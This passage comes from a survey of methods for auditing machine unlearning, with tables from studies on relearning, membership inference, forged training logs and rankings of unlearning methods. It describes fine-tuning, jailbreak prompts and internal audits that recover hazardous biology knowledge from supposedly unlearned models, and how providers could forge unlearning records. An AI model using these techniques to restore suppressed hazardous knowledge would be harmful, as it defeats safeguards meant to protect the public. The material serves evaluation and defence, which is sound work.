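| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Weak filter | 85 million |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Strict filter | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered documents | 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

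In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model unlearned with RMU needed only a seventh as much text to relearn the removed information as the strictly filtered model needed to learn it, so unlearning had left it with a large head start.

Glarou and Jaggi's results show why slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data of a model with about one billion weights. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. This model needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model that had never seen those documents. Since the comparison model already lacked the knowledge in them, missing knowledge can't explain the extra delay, which must come from the gradient ascent. Relearning speed therefore depends on resistance to learning as well as missing knowledge.

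Speeds from different studies are not comparable either. The strictly filtered model in one study needed about 900 times as many tokens as the filtered model in the other. Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens is roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel, which is too little to teach a model medicine. They measured the loss on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, so the model may have caught up mainly by learning how such articles are written.

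Relearning speed becomes even harder to interpret once developers optimise for it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes using the delay in relearning as both a score and a training goal, and tests this on image classifiers. A method that scores well may have removed more information, or may just have made the model harder to train.

### Unlearning methods built to resist relearning

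Deeb and Roger tested their audit on RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model, though a shorter search could have made RepNoise look successful.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report much greater resistance under a similar audit. They observed that a model's activations on the forget set vary mostly along a few directions shared by many examples. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and relearning readily reverses the change. Their approximation for the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is

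$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), aims its changes at these low-variance directions.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten questions before and after fine-tuning on $T$. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that changes the output of each layer's neurons, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes shared directions from the weight updates.

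| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With CIR and MCU together, accuracy after relearning is between 26% and 32%, about the same as the 31.2% for Deeb and Roger's model that had never learned the birthdays. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding MCU alone to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning on the cybersecurity questions only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

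A low score after relearning can also mean that unlearning has destroyed the model's general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning audit on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Versions unlearned with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the other versions regained little because their general abilities had collapsed, and some because unlearning had barely changed them. Collapse doesn't explain the result of Xiao and colleagues, because their best models scored between 63.8% and 64.7% on MMLU, close to the original's 65.1%.

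Their audit could still have missed retained information. Deeb and Roger warn that their audit may fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on the facts in $T$ would then not help the model recall those in $V$. MCU may produce this kind of hiding, since Xiao and colleagues describe the low-variance directions as storing information specific to individual examples. An auditor could check by fine-tuning the model on the facts in $V$ alongside similar facts it has never seen. If the model learned the old facts faster, it must have kept some trace of them. Equal speed would not show that the old facts were gone, because MCU is designed to slow relearning.

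## Statistical audits of whether a record's influence is gone

A statistical audit tests whether anyone can tell that a model trained on a particular record, whereas a relearning audit looks for a fact, such as a birthday or a book title. A model can pass one and fail the other. If Taylor Zimmerman's postcode also appears in documents in the retain set, an auditor may recover it even though the deleted record has left no trace. Conversely, over-suppression can reveal the deletion even if the model no longer produces the postcode.

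The basic tool is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the auditor usually looks at the probability the model gives the record. To audit unlearning, the auditor compares records the model has unlearned with records it was never trained on. After exact unlearning, nobody could tell the two groups apart better than by chance.

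### From error rates to ε

Certified unlearning methods come with a limit on how well any auditor could do. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ a model produced from the retain set alone. Both are random, because training and unlearning involve chance. A method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in S] + \delta$$

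and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Exact unlearning has $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. A larger ε allows the two models to differ more, and δ allows for a small probability outside that limit.

Now let $S$ contain the models that lead an auditor to say "this record was in the training data". The probability on the left is then the auditor's true positive rate (TPR), the share of deleted records they detect. The one on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of never-used records they wrongly flag. Rearranging gives

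$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{TPR - \delta}{FPR}$$

If δ is zero and an auditor flags 20% of deleted records but only 1% of never-used ones, then ε is at least $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, and a developer who claims a smaller value is wrong. If the odds that a record had been used start even, a flag from this auditor raises them to 20 to 1.

Overall accuracy would hide this. With equal numbers of deleted and never-used records, the auditor is right 59.5% of the time. Another auditor who flags 60% of deleted records and 41% of never-used ones has the same accuracy, but that auditor's results show only that ε is at least 0.39. Many studies therefore report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

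The bound also depends on the number of tests. If the 20% and 1% came from 100 records each, their 95% confidence intervals would extend down to 12.7% and up to 5.4%, respectively, and the bound would fall from 3.0 to about 0.8. A low bound therefore never proves that ε is small, since a better attack or more tests might raise the bound.

### Which of 4,500 images did the model unlearn?

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied this reasoning to six unlearning methods. They tested the methods on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, and a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Their auditor reads only the unlearned model's outputs but can rerun training and unlearning.

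For methods without a valid guarantee, the image audit used a pool of 4,500 pictures. In each run, the researchers added a random half of the pool to the training data, trained the model and then made it unlearn that half. The auditor tried to identify which pictures were in that half. Fifty practice runs showed the model's typical confidence on each picture after unlearning it and when it had never been trained on it. In ten further runs, the auditor labelled the 1,500 pictures most likely to have been used as "used" and the 1,500 least likely as "unused", and abstained on the rest. Guessing would get about half of the 3,000 labels right. The researchers converted the average number of correct labels into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

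| Unlearning method | Images, random forget set | Images, forget set mostly from other classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set alone | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

The fourth such method alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. When the forgotten images came mostly from other classes, its bound rose from 0 to 18 and then to 66 as the ascent steps became less frequent.

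The two methods with valid guarantees did far better. Model clipping limits the size of the weights and adds random noise during unlearning. Its bound stayed near zero at every setting, even where the guarantee was as weak as ε = 100,000. Rewind-to-delete, which adds noise at the end, also had small bounds, consistent with its guarantee.

The Hessian-based method shows why a guarantee's assumptions matter. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set. Its developers proved a guarantee for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. A neural network's loss is not convex, and the method had the highest bound of those tested here.

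Solving the published formula for accuracy shows that a bound of 142.5 corresponds to about 71% of the 3,000 labels being right, and 79.5 to about 66%, so even the higher bound doesn't mean the auditor was nearly certain about each picture. The bounds are high because ε here covers the deletion of about 2,250 pictures at once, and many faint traces add up. They can't be compared with the 3.0 in the single-record example.

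The bounds for the two groups of methods are also not on the same scale. For the guaranteed methods, the researchers divided the pool into six batches of 750 pictures, because a single picture's influence would be too weak to detect. There are only 20 ways to choose three of the six batches. By the same formula, an auditor who chose correctly in all 100 runs with model clipping could have shown only that ε was at least 3.2, whereas the ceiling for the other image tests was above 1,000. The near-zero result means that the auditor did little better than guessing, but the gap between 0 and 142.5 partly reflects the design of the tests.

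Sarmasarkar and colleagues also used simple convex problems to check how much their auditor misses. In one, the measured bound was 2.5 for a method with a guarantee of ε = 10. In another, it was 2.3 for a guarantee of ε = 100. Either the audit missed much of the influence or the guarantees were looser than necessary.

The conversion also assumes that δ is zero, but certified methods usually allow a small δ. With thousands of separate pictures to label, even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the formula useless. A high bound is good evidence of poor unlearning, but it doesn't strictly refute a guarantee that includes δ.

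### Records that are hardest to forget

The choice of records can change an audit's result as much as the auditor's access can. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open language models to classify invented online comments by the writer's age or income. They chose classification because membership inference is poorly defined for models that generate text.

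Some researchers argue that earlier audits picked unsuitable records, such as randomly chosen comments. These often resemble others in the training data, so a model can be confident about them without having trained on them. An auditor then struggles to tell which comments were used in training, even with the original model. Failing to tell them apart after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that their influence is gone.

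The U-LiRA+ audit uses comments with deliberately wrong labels, because a model is unlikely to label an enthusiastic film review "negative" unless it trained on that example. For each audited comment, the auditor trains two groups of extra models. One group trains on the comment and then unlearns it, and the other never trains on it. The auditor fits a normal distribution to each group's scores and checks which distribution better explains the audited model's score.

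On the age data, the older audit, U-LiRA, detected 21.01% of the audited comments in the original OPT-1.3b model at a false positive rate of 0.1%. After gradient ascent, U-LiRA+ still detected 17.23%, while U-LiRA detected only 1.63%, which looks like successful unlearning. Ignoring sampling error, these two rates correspond to lower bounds on ε of 5.1 and 2.8, respectively. The conversion is rough because measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% directly takes at least a thousand never-used records, and related tests in the same study used 64 or fewer. In the worst case, U-LiRA+ detected over 70% of unlearned texts, whereas retraining erased the comments thoroughly.

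The 17.23% figure applies to unusual records and is a poor guide to how many ordinary comments an auditor could detect. It still matters for privacy because each person has a right to deletion, including people whose data is unlike anyone else's.

An auditor who also has the original model can look at how a record's score changed. In one test on the other model, Pythia-1.4b, Du and colleagues counted how many records an auditor could identify correctly while making one mistake. Using the loss as the score, the auditor identified about 28 records after retraining and 5 after gradient ascent. Using the logarithm of the odds, the counts were about 4 and 18, so the choice of score reversed which method seemed to leak more. The auditor succeeds against the retrained model by comparing it with the original, as in the attack in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*.

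*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, by Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, also targets vulnerable records individually. Its framework, RULI, uses two attacks. The first tests whether a record was unlearned or never used, and the second tests whether an output came from an unlearned or a retrained model. If unlearning makes a model less confident about everything, the first attack may fail because deleted and never-used records look alike. The second can still succeed, because a retrained model would have normal confidence.

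An attack may also fail because it was trained on poorly chosen examples. *SMI* (2026) points out that conventional attacks learn to separate training data from unseen data, but auditors apply them to unlearned records, which may behave like neither. The paper derives an extra error term for this mismatch and concludes that a failed attack alone does not show that unlearning succeeded.

### What an audit reveals about other people

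Unlearning can also affect the privacy of people whose records stay in the training data. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) tested both unlearned and retained records and found that most existing methods did not protect privacy adequately.

Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) prove in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that, for a class of simple models, the audit itself can add to this problem. They consider a provider who makes only a fraction $\eta$ of the required change to the weights, and an auditor who follows the rules but tries to learn about the retained data. The auditor knows the forget set and sees the probabilities the model returns for each query.

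Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the auditor passes a model that is only partly unlearned, and $\alpha'$ the chance that they reject one that is fully unlearned. Let $\beta$ be the advantage that the answers give them in guessing whether one particular retained record was in the training data. The theorem is

$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)(1 - \alpha - \alpha') - \text{error terms}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

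Here $g$ is the retained record's gradient and $G$ is the summed gradient of the forget set, with lengths adjusted for the loss's curvature. The alignment $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the gradients point along the same line.

The link exists because unlearning the forget set and including the retained record each shift the weights in some direction. If the two directions overlap, a query sensitive to the first shift is also sensitive to the second. For instance, with $\kappa = 0.2$ and both error rates at 5%, the auditor's advantage is at least 0.18 before subtracting the error terms.

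The proof requires a convex training loss, a one-step unlearning update and normally distributed noise in the answers. The gradients must also be somewhat aligned, and the auditor must choose queries independently of the particular retained record. Queries that avoid the leak can exist, but an auditor would already have to know the retained records to design them.

Tang and colleagues conclude that if the number of queries and the noise stay fixed while the training set grows, an auditor can't bring both the error rates and the leak to zero. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one record's effect on any answer is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, and $\beta$ shrinks with that effect. The theorem shows that the two signals are linked, but it doesn't guarantee a leak of any fixed size from a very large model.

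In their experiments with simple classifiers, most retained records had little exposure and a few had much more. When the forget set was at most a tenth of the data, the bound for the most exposed records was at least $0.2(1-\alpha-\alpha')$. Larger forget sets reduced the leak. The researchers also tested neural networks trained on shopping records and images, to which the theorem doesn't apply. More queries again made the auditor better at detecting incomplete unlearning and at inferring which records were in the retain set. They did not test language models.

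A regulator who relies on queries should therefore expect to learn something about people who never asked for deletion. Adding noise to the answers doesn't remove this trade-off between auditing and privacy, because the noise also makes the audit less accurate, and an auditor can compensate by asking more questions.

### The same weights with and without a record

An auditor with full access to the weights doesn't need to query the model, but still can't prove from the weights that a record was deleted. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a provider can reach the same weights, to within a small error, with or without a given record.

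Training usually changes the weights according to the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Different batches can have the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. Suppose a provider keeps a log of every training step and someone asks for a record to be deleted. The provider can look up each batch that contained the record and search for a batch without it that would have produced almost the same update. Replacing the original batches in the log with these substitutes creates a plausible history in which the model never trained on the record, even though the model hasn't changed.

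Thudi and colleagues show on standard models and datasets that a provider can forge a training log so that a model appears to have been trained without a record it actually used. An inspector can recompute every step in the log, but has to accept small discrepancies because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and a forged step can fall within that tolerance. They conclude that unlearning should not be defined by how close a model's weights are to those of a retrained model, and that a provider can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it used.

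The forgery argument shows that training without the deleted record could have produced the same model, but not how likely that was. A provider chooses the forged batches to imitate the deleted record, and ordinary retraining would be very unlikely to pick the same ones. If a model completes Taylor Zimmerman's postcode without a hint, a forged log doesn't remove the postcode from the weights. So the strongest auditor can sometimes prove that a model retains information, but can't prove from the weights or training log that the model never used a record.

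The definition of ε avoids part of this difficulty because it compares probabilities over many possible runs, and forging one history doesn't change how often an algorithm produces each model. The July 2026 audit is therefore right to test an algorithm by running it repeatedly. But it can't establish that a provider ran that algorithm on the model they deployed.

### Verified procedures

Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, in which a provider proves that it carried out a specified procedure. Tang and colleagues describe two versions. One runs the unlearning inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can attest to which program it ran. The other produces a short cryptographic proof that an auditor can check without repeating the computation. It also includes a chain of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to the recorded data.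 In principle, the auditor learns whether the procedure ran correctly while learning little about anyone's data.

People could also check their own deletions by planting a hidden trigger in their records before handing them over. If the model still responds to the trigger after a deletion request, the provider has not unlearned the records. But a dishonest provider can game such tests, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that providers can also forge some records of the unlearning process. Tang and colleagues regard a method that catches dishonest providers, resists forgery and protects the retained data as an open problem. They expect such a method to combine privacy protection during training and unlearning with cryptographic proof.

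Even a flawless proof that a provider ran an unlearning algorithm does not show that the algorithm worked. A provider could prove that it had run gradient ascent on the image classifier, but an auditor could still label about two thirds of the chosen pictures correctly. The proof also would not show that the provider had deleted the original model or every other copy of the record.

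## Comparing unlearning methods fairly when auditors differ

Developers want the unlearning method that leaves the least information behind, but which method does so can depend on the auditor. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues on birth years, NPO ranked last of four methods when the auditor asked plain questions, but first when the auditor took the lowest error from nine audits. The nine audits, which include the plain question, combine three decoding rules (ordinary, most likely permitted characters, least likely permitted characters) with three levels of numerical precision in the weights.

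| Unlearning method | Birth year, plain question | Birth year, lowest of nine | Insurance number, plain question | Insurance number, lowest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Gradient difference | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

These are average errors, so a higher figure looks like better unlearning. The published table has no model name, but the model is probably Qwen3-8B, because the table is in the appendix on that model. The table's plain error of 0.50 for NPO on birth years also differs from the 0.55 reported for DeepSeek-7B.

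### What a guess would score

The ranking by plain questions is misleading because an error can be too high. For birth years, an error of 1 means a miss of 20 years or more. A model that picks one of the 31 years from 1975 to 2005 at random has an expected error of

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{d=1}^{30}\frac{2(31-d)}{31^2}\min(d,20)\approx 0.49$$

where $d$ is the distance in years. NPO's 0.50 may therefore mean that the model has no idea when these people were born. An error of 1.00 can't come from random guessing within the range, because most guesses would land less than 20 years from the truth. The scoring program records a reply without digits as the year 0 and reads the first four digits of any other reply, so a refusal or a long run of fives gets the maximum error. Gradient ascent came first on plain questions because it had left the model unable to name a plausible year.

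The lowest errors also need careful interpretation. A model that answered "1990" for everybody would have an expected error of 0.39, which is lower than NPO's 0.43. Taking the lowest of nine results also makes the auditor look more accurate. If an auditor guessed randomly once for each of 20 people, the lowest error from nine independent attempts would average about 0.39 too. NPO's 0.43 is therefore no evidence that the model retained birth years.

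Gradient ascent's error of 0.32 is harder to judge because luck could account for its distance from 0.39. Inverse decoding gave exactly this error at all three levels of precision, as it would if the model gave everybody the same year. The KL penalty's error of 0.07 is far too low to be luck. Even with only five people in the forget set, the evidence against the three methods based on gradient ascent is much stronger on insurance numbers, because random guessing would give an error somewhat below 0.9.

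### The share of information recovered

To separate retained information from guessing, an auditor can run the same audit on three models and calculate the share recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{U - R}{O - R}$$

$U$, $R$ and $O$ are the scores of the unlearned, retrained and original models. The share is 0 if the audit extracts no more from the unlearned model than from the retrained model, which never learned the information, and 1 if it extracts as much as from the original.

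If a model retains a fraction $k$ of the answers and gets the rest right at the retrained model's success rate, $R$, its score is $S = k + (1-k)R$, so $k = (S-R)/(1-R)$. Dividing the unlearned model's $k$ by the original's cancels $1-R$ and gives the formula for the share recovered. This share is therefore the fraction of the answers in the original model that the unlearned model still retains, provided that it gets the rest right at rate $R$.

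The formula also works for errors, because the numerator and the denominator both change sign. With $R = 0.49$ and $O = 0$, the error of 0.07 after unlearning with the KL penalty gives a share of 0.86. Gradient ascent's plain error of 1.00 gives a share of −1.04. A negative share means that the unlearned model does worse than one that never had the information, because of over-suppression or because its replies have broken down.

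The share recovered depends heavily on $R$, the retrained model's score. In the adaptive text-only audit by Gupta and colleagues, the judge counted 72.8% to 84.3% of the unlearned models' replies as leaks, compared with 87.5% for the original model. If a retrained model never triggered the judge, the share recovered would be 0.83 to 0.96. If it hypothetically did so in 60% of replies, the share would be 0.47 to 0.88. At 80%, the share would be −0.96 to 0.57, because only 7.5 percentage points would separate the retrained and original models. Small errors in any of the three scores would then change the result a lot, so an audit on which a retrained model scores nearly as high as the original can't rank unlearning methods.

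Reisizadeh and colleagues measured all three models on TOFU. Their scores for NPO give a recovered share of 0.31 with one reply per question and 0.47 with the most revealing of 128 replies. Dividing the unlearned model's score by the original's would give 0.72 and 0.84. Most of that apparent retention is guessing, but the recovered share still rises with the number of replies, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of replies for every method.

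If an auditor has several decoding rules, "the same audit" should mean applying all of them to all three models and using each model's best result. Inverse decoding alone would do no better than a guess on the original model, where the correct characters are the most likely ones, and the denominator would be useless. With the whole set, the original model gets a full score through ordinary decoding, and the retrained model benefits from repeated tries as much as the unlearned one does.

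### Eight methods under eleven audits

Che and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the hazardous biology in WMDP and saved eight versions of the model for each method. They also included one published model, for a total of 65 models.

Five of the eleven audits add text to the prompt, and two of these five use gradients to find that text. The other six change the model's embeddings, activations or weights, for instance by deleting the least important weights or training the model further.

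The table shows the accuracy of each method's best version on the biology questions. ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, PB&J removes selected directions from the activations, and latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the activations during unlearning to make the unlearning more robust.

| Method | Plain questions | Best text audit | Best internal audit | Published unlearning score | Score under internal audit |
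|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.73 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
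| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

The published score rewards a fall in accuracy on the biology questions and subtracts any loss of general ability:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [G(M) - G(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

$M$ is the original model, $M'$ the unlearned one, $W$ accuracy on the biology questions and $G$ a weighted average of three general tests. Che and colleagues calculated $W$ from plain questions. The last column, which is not in their paper, repeats the calculation using both models' accuracy under the best internal audit.

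Circuit breaking and ELM look almost perfect when auditors ask plain questions. Under internal audits, ELM's model is as accurate as the original, and RMU has the best score, but it is only 0.17. TAR held accuracy down to 0.36, but its model had lost most of its ability to write coherent answers. Success against one kind of audit also doesn't guarantee success against another. RMU has the second-lowest accuracy under internal audits but only the sixth-lowest under text audits.

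Che and colleagues chose which version of each method to report by its plain score, so another version might have held up better. They also had no control model without the biology knowledge, and some of their audits trained the models on biology papers, which could have taught the models something new. Such learning is unlikely to explain much of the recovery. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, and one step is too little to teach a model the answers to so many different questions.

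The missing control makes it harder to say how much knowledge survived. If $R$ is set to 25%, the score expected from guessing, the best internal audit recovers a share of 0.70 from RMU's model. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of these questions right, and setting $R$ to 46% lowers the share to 0.44.

### Using one audit to predict another

An auditor can't try every prompt, so it would help if one audit could predict the results of others. The five text audits of Che and colleagues mostly agreed, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 across the 65 models. An auditor who has run one therefore learns fairly little from a second. Correlations involving the internal audits were more varied and generally weaker. The researchers also predicted the worst result of any text audit from four other audits. Their predictions correlated with the results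 at 0.77 when they used only text audits and at 0.83 when they could include internal audits.

Fine-tuning also rarely underestimated what prompts could achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning audits raised accuracy at least as much as the best text audit. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a text audit whose details the researchers building the unlearned models didn't know. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that audit on 60 of the 65 models.

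A model that reveals little after fine-tuning will therefore probably reveal little when prompted. The reverse doesn't follow, since most of these models revealed little when prompted but revealed the information after fine-tuning. Only some internal audits can replace a text audit. After one of Patil and colleagues' edits to GPT-J, for example, asking paraphrased questions recovered far more of the deleted answers than inspecting the model's activations did.

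The predictions also failed to carry over to other questions. How much an internal audit raised a model's WMDP score did little to predict its result on the Institute's own test of hazardous biology, once the researchers had controlled for its unaudited WMDP score. The 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 65 models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and eight versions from one training run are far from independent.

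An audit with more access to the model doesn't necessarily need more computation. The fine-tuning audits needed far fewer passes through the model than the gradient-guided searches for text, which took up to 25,600. Giving every audit the same amount of computation would therefore put the text audits at a disadvantage. It is more useful to give each audit its own budget and keep that budget the same for every unlearning method.

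### Testing the scores on models with a known history

Auditors also have to choose a score. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested twelve scores on models whose training data they knew. They trained 30 small Llama models on TOFU with the 20 authors in its largest forget set included, and 30 without those authors. They varied the training text in both groups so that a score could not succeed by recognising the format. Some models in the first group learned the facts from paraphrases or long biographies, and some in the second trained on the same questions with wrong answers, or on biographies of celebrities.

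A good score should be higher for models that know the facts. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group outscores one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They then took roughly 400 unlearned models, kept those that had passed on the score in question and stayed useful, and checked whether the verdict survived quantization and relearning. For relearning, they trained unlearned and retrained models on the forget set and compared how fast the score rose:

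$$\text{robustness} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{rise for the retrained model}}{\text{rise for the unlearned model}}\right)$$

If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much, the robustness is 0.5, and the model probably retained information that the earlier score did not reflect. The table gives six of the twelve scores.

| Score | Separating the two groups | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning |
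|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which reflects how little of an answer the auditor has to supply before the model completes it, did best overall. Exact memorisation, the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, came second. In about a fifth of pairs, word overlap ranked a model that had never seen the authors above one that had, which is another reason to be cautious about the many audits that rely on it. Adding a jailbreak prompt before measuring word overlap improved the separation between the two kinds of model only from 0.79 to 0.83.

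The truth ratio separated the two groups best, yet models that passed on it often relearned the forgotten facts much faster than a retrained model. The first test contains no unlearned models, so it can't show whether a score detects information that a model holds but doesn't express. A harder test could use a collection of models like the half-frozen one that Deeb and Roger built, which certainly retained birthdays it had stopped giving. This would show directly which scores miss hidden knowledge.

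### When the retrained model loses the ranking

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods, and the order changed with how they combined three scores. The memorisation score rises as the model reveals less, the utility score covers general ability and fluency, and the privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference tests match those of a retrained model. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low.

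| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

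When privacy is left out of the ranking, gradient difference rises from last place to first and SimNPO drops from first to sixth. The harmonic mean of the retrained model's memorisation and utility scores is 0.47, but the paper prints 0.58 in both rankings, apparently carrying the figure over from the first.

With a score of 0.47, the retrained model would rank below six of the eight unlearning methods. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so a ranking that places it below models trained on that set rewards over-suppression rather than unlearning. Its memorisation score is only 0.31 because it can guess parts of TOFU's answers, while gradient difference reaches 0.97 by making those answers far less likely than they would be for a model that had never seen them. Calculating where the retrained model would rank is an easy check on any combined score.

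Tuning can distort a ranking as well. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 attempts at finding good settings, which is fairer than comparing a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one. They picked the best attempt by memorisation and utility, because a developer usually has no retrained model to measure privacy against. That choice favours settings that over-suppress, which the final ranking then penalises. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 may therefore reflect how the researchers picked its settings as much as it reflects NPO itself. They acknowledge that the selection rule can change the ranking considerably, and they leave open which rule is best.

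### Facts that the model should keep

An audit can also mistake knowledge that a model was supposed to keep for failed unlearning. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues looked for such facts in *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026), using MUSE, a benchmark in which models unlearn news articles or Harry Potter books. A program turned the text into simple statements relating two things, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". It extracted 24,763 statements from the news articles to be forgotten and 41,123 from the books. About a third of each also appeared in the retain set. A retrained model would have learned these facts too, so a correct answer about them doesn't show that unlearning failed.

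The researchers then had a language model write test questions, with and without the shared facts. On the news articles, removing the shared facts cut the number of questions from 126,224 to 69,609. The number that unlearned models answered with all the words of the reference answer fell by 71% to 73%, partly because there were fewer questions. A model unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL penalty answered 10.5% of the questions correctly with the shared facts and 5.3% without them, so the shared facts had roughly doubled its apparent retention. By these figures, overlap makes unlearning look worse, although Jiang and colleagues write that it makes unlearning look more effective than it is.

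MUSE's own questions have the same problem. By a rough count based on matching names, they touch on 2,922 of the statements from the books, and only 473 remain after the shared ones are removed. This suggests that a model could lose marks on MUSE for knowledge it was allowed to keep. The 84% drop in statements doesn't mean that 84% of the questions are unsuitable, though, because one question about Harry and Ron can match many statements.

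Removing exact matches only partly solves the problem. The program detects a shared fact only if both texts yield the same names and the same relation, so it misses many paraphrases. In a manual check, only 76% of its statements for news and 61% for books were accurate. Llama 2, the model in these tests, may also have learned a fact in pretraining even if that fact is absent from the retain set.

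Auditing a retrained model handles all of these cases. The retrained model answers the questions that the retain set or pretraining covers, which raises $R$, so the share recovered counts only the rest. Jiang and colleagues report results for the original model but none for a retrained one. The model gave 4,688 correct answers before unlearning and 3,702 after unlearning with the KL penalty, but without a retrained model we can't tell how much of the remaining knowledge should have been removed.

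### Matching the auditor to the deployment

A claim that a model has forgotten something is incomplete without a description of what the auditor could do. The auditor should have at least as much access to the model as outsiders will have.

| How people can use the model | What an outsider can do | Audits the verdict needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Send text, many times | Adaptive questions and repeated sampling |
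| Service that returns probabilities | Also read some of the logits | Also decoding audits, limited to the probabilities shown |
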